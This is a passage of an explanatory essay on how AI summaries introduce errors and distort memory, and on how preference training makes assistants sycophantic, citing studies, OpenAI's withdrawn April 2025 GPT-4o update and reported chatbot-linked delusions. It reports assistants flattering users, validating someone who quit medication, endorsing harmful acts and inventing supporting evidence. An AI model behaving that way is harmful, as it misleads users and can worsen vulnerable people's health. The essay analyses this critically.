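1 − (8/9)^6 ≈ 0.51,

or about 51%. With the most generous rate of 5.3%, it would be 28%.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because one mistake often causes several. If an assistant retrieves a report on the wrong drug, everything it takes from that report will be wrong for the drug the user asked about. The share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim could range from 11%, if such claims always filled a whole summary, to 67%, if no summary contained more than one.

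Xu and colleagues' data suggest that errors cluster. The overviews they studied averaged 13 claims. If every overview had exactly 13 and errors were independent, only about 22% would be free of unsupported claims, but 41.9% were. Differences in length explain part of the gap, since short overviews have fewer chances to go wrong, but probably not all of it. In 64 overviews, the checker found no supported claims at all. The chance that a six-claim summary contains at least one unsupported claim is therefore probably somewhat below 51%.

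Google's overviews did better on health, where the cited pages supported 94.8% of claims, although the sample contained only 74 health overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* identified 24,060 statements in medical overviews but could compare only 12,175 of them with a cited source. The rest had no citation or depended on pages that the researchers could not retrieve, so patients may be unable to verify those statements.

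### News, elections and propaganda

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the best-known measurement of how accurately assistants answer news questions, is now more than a year old. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. Journalists graded over 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in about a third, and major accuracy issues, such as invented or outdated information, in 20%. The problems appeared in all 14 languages studied. The graders worked for organisations that compete with assistants for readers' attention, which might have made them stricter. They also knew the stories well, so they were well placed to notice omissions.

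The EBU's 45% is a share of answers, while Xu and colleagues' 11% for Google is a share of claims, so the two can't be compared directly. Counted by answer, 58% of Google's overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. This doesn't show that Google did worse than the assistants, because the EBU figure covers only issues that journalists judged significant, while an unsupported claim could be as minor as a ticketing site that no source mentions.

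In a more recent test, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). 90% of the election answers failed a broader standard that included bias and the choice of sources. People who disagree about politics will disagree about what counts as bias, so the figure for factual errors is more informative. It does not show that assistants have got worse since the EBU's study, which used different questions and counted only major accuracy problems in its 20%.

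Assistants did better on foreign propaganda. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested them on false stories spread by foreign governments. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly challenged the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results also usually challenged them, but did less well than the chatbots.

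The comparison with search matters because people would otherwise have used a search engine. A search engine looks for pages that match a query, so someone who types in a false story may get several pages that repeat it. A chatbot can flag the story as false. This is probably why the chatbots did better, and it helps readers who don't know which sites a foreign government runs.

The result also depends on the chatbot. In another NewsGuard test that month, ten Western chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 24% of the time, compared with 53% for seven Chinese chatbots. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) attribute the difference mainly to the Chinese chatbots' refusal to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Refusals leave users uninformed but do not give them false beliefs.

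Language can matter as much as the model. Euronews (2025) described a French newspaper's test in which Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English but 31% in French. All these tests start from claims the testers know to be false, so the failure rates are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Science without its qualifications

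Overgeneralisation is easy to miss in such tests because an overgeneralised sentence can look like a fair paraphrase of its source. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to measure overgeneralisation directly.

The researchers looked for three changes in wording. A summary might leave out who took part, so that a result about some patients became a result about patients in general. It might change "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective", which makes one trial's outcome sound like a settled fact. Or it might turn a finding that a drug helped in a study into advice that doctors should prescribe it.

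Most of the models produced summaries with broader claims than the originals, even when Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

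Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so progress in other abilities did not automatically fix the problem. All ten models are now out of date, and the trend may not have continued. What counts as an error is also debatable. Scientists often write that a drug "reduces" blood pressure and expect their colleagues to know that they mean under the conditions of the trial, but a patient reading a summary may not know this.

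Preference training may contribute to errors in AI summaries if raters tend to pick the shorter and more definite of two versions, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this explanation in their comparison.

### More confidence than the model has

Readers could allow for errors if they knew which answers to doubt. The probability a language model assigns to each possible answer provides some information about this. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) examines how much of that information reaches users.

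Researchers gave models multiple-choice and short-answer questions and recorded the models' internal confidence in their answers. They then showed people the questions with the models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The "calibration gap" is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's. The "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

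Steyvers and colleagues found that people thought a language model's answers were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty, people judged the answers' accuracy better. Readers were evidently willing to take uncertainty into account, but the usual explanations gave them little sign of it.

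The models in these experiments, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are several generations old. Better models could close the average gap between users' confidence and the models' accuracy without helping users spot particular mistakes. Suppose users are 85% confident in every answer. If a model is right 70% of the time, they overrate it by 15 percentage points. If a newer model is right 85% of the time, their confidence is correct on average, but they still can't tell which 15% of its answers are wrong.

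A smoothly written summary can hide two kinds of uncertainty, a problem that Steyvers and colleagues did not study. The model may have low confidence in its reading of a source, and whoever wrote the source may have been unsure of the result.

### Influence that readers underestimate

People also misjudge how far a summary has swayed them. In a randomised experiment reported in *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags from Amazon for a friend. Participants first read the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each step, they rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales.

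The researchers reversed judgements in Amazon's AI summaries to make favourable and unfavourable versions. For example, "easy to set up" became "hard to set up", while the rest of the wording stayed much the same. They also chose favourable or unfavourable reviews, so the summary and the reviews sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted.

On average, a summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points towards its verdict. Unfavourable summaries had more effect than favourable ones. Summaries had much more influence when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

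Participants also ranked the sources by how helpful they were. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28%. So the summary was the stronger influence nearly twice as often as people recognised. The gap may be wider, because Wang and colleagues also report that in 27.8% of cases the summary had more influence on people's willingness to buy but they still ranked the reviews higher. That share should exclude the cases where people recognised the summary's influence.

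This comparison was exploratory, and some of the result has an innocent explanation. If a favourable summary raises a reader's rating from three to five, favourable reviews read afterwards can't raise it further, even if the reader finds them more helpful and would have reached the same view from them alone. Helpfulness is also not quite the same as influence, since a reader might sensibly rank the reviews higher for confirming claims that the summary made without support.

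The effect of order is better established, because Wang and colleagues randomised the order and predicted its effect in advance. It also matters more in practice, because Amazon and Google both put the summary above the material it summarises, where it has the most influence. The study's participants also had to read the reviews, which could correct a misleading first impression, whereas many people who read an AI Overview never open a link that might do the same.

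A summary can also be more persuasive than the texts it condenses. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study at the University of California, San Diego, in which 83.7% of people said they would buy a product after reading AI summaries of positive reviews, compared with 52.3% of those who read the original reviews. Even satisfied customers often mention problems such as a weak battery or a late delivery, which a short summary may leave out.

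### When people have seen the event themselves

People may not reliably notice errors in a summary of something they witnessed, because its wording could change what they remember. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, replacing "hit" for some people with "smashed into", "bumped" or "contacted". Those who heard "smashed" gave higher estimates. A week later, people who had heard that word were also more likely to report broken glass, although the film showed none.

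Four years later, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian near a road sign. Some participants then received information that described a stop sign as a yield sign, or the reverse, and they did worse when asked which sign they had seen. Psychologists use the term "misinformation effect" when information received after an event changes what people report about it.

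Sim and colleagues repeated the idea with AI summaries. They first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of two 25-second videos, five from each model for each video. The videos were identical except that one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. SmarterArticles reports that every summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. On average, the summaries left out about half of the event's central details, and 60% of them added things not in the video, such as extra pedestrians. Twenty summaries of two animated clips cannot establish a general error rate, and describing a video is a different task from condensing an article.

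In the experiment, people watched one of the videos and came back one or two days later to read a summary and then answer 12 questions about the video, each with two possible answers. The misleading summaries gave the wrong sign. The researchers had edited them, using text from other AI summaries to swap one sign for the other, so the errors did not come directly from the models.

Of the people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The analysis covered 328 people, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Almost all of them (96.6%) correctly remembered whether the video took place by day or at night, so they had not simply forgotten it.

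A simple model helps to interpret the gap. Suppose each person either remembers the sign (a share *r*), follows the summary (*f*) or guesses (*g*). Guessers are right half the time, so

r + f + g/2 = 0.836 after an accurate summary, and

r + g/2 = 0.448 after a misleading one.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *f* = 0.388. The three shares add up to one, so *g* is about 0.33 and *r* is about 0.28. On this reading, about 39% of people took the sign from the summary, and about 28% would have chosen correctly regardless of what it contained.

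We can't tell from the model what went on in the minds of that 39%. Some may have seen a stop sign and come to remember a yield sign. Others may never have noticed the sign, or may have remembered it faintly and trusted the text more. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made this objection to Loftus's experiments in 1985. When they offered people a choice between the original item and a new one that nobody had suggested, people who had been misled chose correctly about as often as those who had not. Sim and colleagues' two-choice question about the sign cannot distinguish a changed memory from misplaced trust.

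There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect in daily life. Participants read the summary just before the test, and Loftus, Miller and Burns had found that misleading information does more harm then than straight after the event. The sign was also easy to overlook, and a summary that left out the collision would be much less likely to make people forget it.

An earlier experiment using GPT-4o found less danger in summaries. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how people formed more false memories when a chatbot slipped false details into a conversation, but misleading summaries alone caused no significant increase. The experiments used different material and tests, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical. Together, they show that a wrong summary can change what people report about their own experience,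 but not how often this happens.

### Why checking can fail

Organisations that use AI summaries for serious purposes usually rely on a person to correct them. In several American states, for example, police officers file reports that software drafted from their body-camera audio. The officers were there, so it seems reasonable to expect them to notice mistakes.

This works as long as the officer's memory is independent of the draft. Suppose one report in ten names the wrong road sign, and officers miss the mistake 16% of the time, roughly the error rate among Sim and colleagues' participants who had read an accurate summary. In 1,000 reports, there would be 100 mistakes, and officers would miss 16. But officers have to read the draft to check it. If its mistakes affect them as the misleading summaries affected participants, they would miss 55 of the 100.

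The figures are only illustrative, since the experiment tested recognition without asking anyone to correct a report. The true difference could be smaller, because an officer looking for mistakes may read more sceptically. It could also be larger, since participants who read an accurate summary may have done well partly because it reminded them of the right sign.

Sim and colleagues conclude that an AI system's mistakes may distort the memories of the people who are supposed to correct them. An officer whose memory has been distorted by an AI-drafted report will feel no doubt when checking it, because the draft matches what they remember, and will sign it with more confidence than before. A second officer who has read the same draft may also agree, which looks like independent confirmation even though both may have taken the same detail from the draft.

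Trying harder to remember is unlikely to solve this, because the draft has already influenced the officer's memory by the time they try. The officer could write down what they remember before opening the draft, or go back to the recording, but either would take up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

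## Why do assistants confirm what users already believe?

Sycophancy produces mistakes that lean towards what the user already thinks, and people have little reason to question an answer they expected. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer is likely to be told yes, and so is someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Both users may become more confident, though they can't both be right.

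### How training rewards agreement

In preference training, the probability that raters prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between the scores that the reward model gives them. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It takes no account of why a response won. Suppose raters reward two things, so that a response's score is

r = q + b × a.

Here q is how good the response seems to the rater, a is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the bonus for agreeing. If two responses seem equally good but only one agrees with the user, and b is 0.4, raters will pick that one about 60% of the time. A developer could easily overlook such a mild preference.

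Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose two responses are equally good but the agreeable one scores b higher, and let β be the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The optimal trade-off between score and penalty then multiplies the original odds of the agreeable response by e^(b/β). If b is 0.4, β is 0.1, and the original model was equally likely to give either response, the odds become e^4, or about 55 to 1, so the trained model would agree about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum, but a slight preference among raters could clearly produce near-constant agreement.

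The bonus for agreement decides which answer training favours only when it is larger than the difference in quality that raters see. If a user claims that 7 × 8 is 54 and raters notice the error, an answer that agrees will lose more in q than it gains from b, so training will favour the correction. Raters are much less likely to notice when a user misremembers a drug's side effects or gives only one side of a quarrel.

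An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and that people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, especially if that person is a user. Someone rating a stranger's conversation has less reason to prefer an answer that agrees with the stranger.

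### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, by adding another reward signal to its training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In the formula above, the update probably increased b.

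OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of its replies. One person had answered a version of the trolley problem by saving a toaster instead of some cows and cats, and ChatGPT replied that this was not "wrong", according to CNN (2025). Another said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, according to Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

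OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before release. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was unlikely to detect it because it measured whether people liked the answers, which was what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve.

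Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. The company says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a New York Times investigation found that the team responsible for the model's tone had called this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If so, OpenAI already had the warning that a better test would have given it. Users who tried the version had returned more often, which counted in its favour.

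By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of several personalities. That choice should help people who find flattery annoying, but someone who enjoys it may choose the most flattering personality.

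### How sycophantic are current models?

Researchers can measure sycophancy by asking a model a question, objecting to its answer and seeing whether it changes that answer. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes SycEval, a study of this kind that tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58% of interactions, including cases where the model had been wrong and the user's objection led it to the right answer. Objections that came with a citation were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer. The models evidently did not check whether the citation supported the claim.

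Advice about personal life can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared models' responses with people's. On average, the 11 models tested, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

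A third set contained 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. The typical model took an explicit position on only 1,432 of the statements, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set.

More recent models seem to resist users' mistakes on factual questions. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. One model played a user who expressed a misconception over a short conversation, and the model being tested then answered a multiple-choice question about the subject. The researchers counted how often it switched from a previously correct answer to the user's mistaken one. With the conversation in front of it, GPT-5.2 did this on 1.1% of science and medical questions. It chose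 the same wrong options 1.3% of the time when the researchers asked again without any conversation, so the user's opinion had no detectable effect.

On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.0% without the conversation to 5.7% with it. These low rates can't be compared directly with the 51% from Reddit, because choosing an option in a dilemma is a different task from telling someone that they behaved badly. A model could get better at dilemmas and still be too kind to users who behaved badly.

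### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which the Reddit forum had blamed the person they were playing. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model instructed either to be sycophantic or not to be. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

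| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each number is the difference in average rating between people who received the sycophantic reply and those who received the critical one. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. Even so, one point on a seven-point scale is a large difference for one conversation. In an exploratory analysis of messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

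Because every participant received either approval or disapproval, the experiments cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct. The first two experiments give better evidence of distortion because outsiders had already judged the conduct, although those judgments came from an American internet forum. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, and people may well have changed their minds by the next day.

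Participants trusted replies less when they were labelled as AI-written, but the replies affected their judgement just as much. Participants also rated sycophantic replies as 9% to 15% better in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. Preference training uses ratings like these, so it may teach the next model to give more sycophantic answers even when they leave users worse off.

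*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had been told to validate their views, told to challenge them or given no special instructions. A control group chatted with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and healthcare.

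According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, but they came from one brief conversation. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the experiment is stronger evidence about deliberately sycophantic chatbots than about the chatbots people normally use.

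In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of validation and information. Some chatbots supplied facts while agreeing or disagreeing with people, and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on people's attitudes, while validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. Making an assistant less gushing could therefore leave the more important problem, its one-sided facts, unchanged.

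In both sets of experiments, people mistook agreement for fairness. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones were highly biased. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the sycophantic models "objective" or "honest", and the replies had more effect on people who thought the source was objective.

### How much an agreement is worth

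A user who trusts an agreeable assistant can reach the wrong conclusion by perfectly good reasoning. Suppose a woman is 50% sure that a supplement helps people sleep. She believes that her assistant agrees with true claims 90% of the time and with false ones 30% of the time. On her assumptions, an agreement is three times as likely if the claim is true, so each one should triple the odds. If she asks three times and the answers are independent, the odds go from 1 to 1 to

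(0.9 / 0.3)³ = 27 to 1,

and her confidence rises from 50% to 27/28, or about 96%.

If the assistant agrees whatever she says, though, it is equally likely to agree whether or not the supplement works. Each agreement should therefore leave her confidence at 50%, and she has gained 46 points without any evidence. Even if the supplement does work, her belief is badly supported.

Most assistants fall somewhere in between. Suppose hers agrees automatically half the time and otherwise behaves as she thinks. It then agrees with 95% of true claims and 65% of false ones, so three agreements would justify odds of (0.95/0.65)³, or about 3.1 to 1, which is 76% confidence. But she should take its objections as seriously as those of an honest adviser. The assistant she imagines disputes 10% of true claims and 70% of false ones, while the actual one disputes 5% and 35%, so both are seven times as likely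 to dispute a false claim as a true one.

It is also doubtful that the three answers are independent. If the second and third repeat the first, even an honest assistant has given her only one piece of evidence, which supports odds of 3 to 1, or 75% confidence.

### Can a perfect reasoner still be misled?

In the sleep example, the assistant's answers did not depend on how the woman's opinion changed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chatbot whose answers do depend on the user's changing opinion. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, which means she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts by giving a 50% probability to each of two possible answers to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe.

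In Chandra and colleagues' model, a conversation has 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability π it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user assumes that every report is honest and impartial, and updates her beliefs accordingly. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral if she ever becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer.

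With an impartial chatbot, users almost never reach 99% confidence in a false belief. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user would need 12 more misleading reports than truthful ones to get there. The chance of that is at most (0.4/0.6)^12, or about 0.8%. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each setting, the rate of these spirals into false belief rose with π, which is how often the chatbot was sycophantic. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot, and it reached 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

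Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything lowered the rate but did not remove the effect. If the user voices the false opinion, a sycophantic chatbot that reports only true evidence can still support her unless both pieces of evidence point the other way, which happens 36% of the time. She therefore gets misleading evidence in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. If she voices the true opinion, she gets misleading evidence in only 16% of rounds. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, misleading reports outnumber those that point to the truth on average, and each makes her more likely to voice the false opinion again. Three misleading reports in a row early on are enough to take her past that point. Rathje and colleagues' finding that selective facts changed attitudes more than praise did fits this mechanism well.

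Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She was much less likely to spiral. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but at higher values she tended to notice the flattery and discount it. She found it harder to detect sycophancy in a chatbot that only selected true facts than in one that made things up.

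The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" makes this sound worse than it is. The user who spirals half the time reasons perfectly, but from the false premise that her chatbot is impartial. The informed user has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave, which limits how often she can go wrong. She starts with odds of 1 to 1, and if she calculates correctly, her odds for the false side cannot rise above that on average. If they reached 99 to 1 in more than one conversation in 99, the average would exceed 1 to 1. She can therefore spiral in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged across the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that small increases still matter when a billion people use chatbots, but the large rates in their results depend on users who assume the chatbot is impartial.

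Several of the model's assumptions matter in practice.

- **The user has no other source of information.** Suppose she firmly believes the falsehood and her chatbot always selects true facts that support her. If she also met one impartial fact per round from elsewhere, this would slow her drift towards certainty by about 70%, and two would reverse it. A person who still talks to sceptical friends is therefore much safer than someone who has stopped.
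- **The chatbot has only two facts to choose from.** With ten, it could find a true fact that supported the false view in 99.4% of rounds, so insisting on accuracy would protect the user far less than the simulation suggests.
- **A chatbot might be sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.** Chandra and colleagues take this rough estimate of π from SycEval, which also counted models that changed a wrong answer to a right one. The true value could be much lower.

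Chandra and colleagues are not quite right to describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist spiraling, because someone who ignores chatbots altogether never spirals, although they also learn nothing from them. The researchers chose the model's settings for plausibility and did not fit it to actual conversations, so it can explain how a spiral might work but cannot predict how many people will have one.

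### When the assistant remembers

Assistant memory can carry a user's mistake from one conversation into the next. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer have since tested this by feeding their simulated conversations into three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. Each system extracted short notes, and the model then answered the question with the notes in its context instead of the conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one.

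| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Other models showed the same pattern. With Mem0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% to 40.2%, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8% on the moral dilemmas.

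The notes did more harm than the conversations they came from because of what the systems left out. Suppose a man tells his assistant that antibiotics cure flu, and it explains that they don't work on viruses. If the system saves only "believes antibiotics cure flu", the assistant starts the next conversation with a record of his mistake but not of the correction. Bensal and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the conversations. When the simulated assistant argued with the user instead of supporting him, Mem0's rate on the moral dilemmas hardly changed (43.7% and 42.1%), so its notes seem to have left out the assistant's objections. Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted his mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

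The model tended to follow the notes in memory about the simulated user's view whether he was right or wrong. When he was right, the notes corrected 72% to 87% of the model's wrong answers on the moral dilemmas and around 40% on science and medicine.

Bensal and colleagues tried three fixes on Mem0, the most consistently sycophantic of the systems. A warning that the notes might contain misconceptions reduced its rate of sycophancy on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation when making the notes reduced it to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of what both sides had said worked best, reducing it to 12.8%. The summaries also did slightly better than Mem0 on a separate test of remembering facts from long conversations (75.7% against 73.6%).

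The researchers do not yet recommend replacing memory notes with summaries in real products. Their method could not update an old summary when a user changed their mind, so contradictions would build up over months. Language models also wrote the test conversations, and real users don't always talk at length about a misconception just before asking about it. Some deference on moral questions is reasonable, since people may want advice that fits their values, but it is harder to defend in these tests because the dilemmas came from a collection that left out controversial moral rules.

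*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with real users, found less cause for concern, but it did not measure whether the chatbots were sycophantic. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them.

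On the last day, the researchers tested for overreliance by having the chatbot suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ideas. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others did. They accepted more of the plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot had no information about them, by about half a suggestion (p = 0.027), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for their number. Accepting a plausible idea also isn't a mistake. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, whether or not it had information about them.

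Neither study settles whether memory distorts people's beliefs. Bensal and colleagues showed that notes can make a model repeat a user's mistake, but no real user read the answers. Akbulut and colleagues had real users, but their test was about household objects, and few people have strong mistaken beliefs about those for a chatbot to confirm. After a pilot, they also told all the chatbots not to make conversations more emotional, which may have removed some of the behaviour that makes a long memory risky.

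### Reports of delusions

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks, according to press reports cited by Chandra and colleagues, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut himself off from his family. He had no history of mental illness. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions still worsened. This suggests that warning people may not be enough, and it is a worse outcome than one would expect from Chandra and colleagues' informed user.

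The Human Line Project, which documents such cases, had recorded almost 300 by late 2025. Chandra and colleagues also cite reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful death lawsuits. According to The Decoder, The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project's cases and those found by the Times may overlap.

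Some of this began before the update that OpenAI withdrew. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The update was fully in place for only a few days in late April, so it cannot explain delusions that had developed in the weeks before.

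In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose a feedback loop much like the one in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. A user voices an unusual belief, the chatbot adapts to it and affirms it, and the user returns with a stronger version. They think people with mental health conditions face the greatest risk, because illness can impair their ability to test beliefs against reality and isolation removes the people who might disagree. Two of the researchers treat patients in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in people who used chatbots heavily while developing psychosis or mania.

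It is difficult to tell from published reports of psychosis among chatbot users whether the chatbots caused it. A person entering a manic episode may sleep little, talk a great deal and develop grand ideas, and may use a chatbot heavily because it is available at any hour. Heavy use could therefore be either a symptom of the illness or a cause. A count of cases also can't show whether psychosis is more common than it would be without chatbots. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If 1 in 10,000 people developed psychosis in a given year regardless of technology, 50,000 of those users would have done so, and many would have talked to ChatGPT about what they were experiencing. On the other hand, the published cases could be a small fraction of the real number, since most families never contact a journalist.

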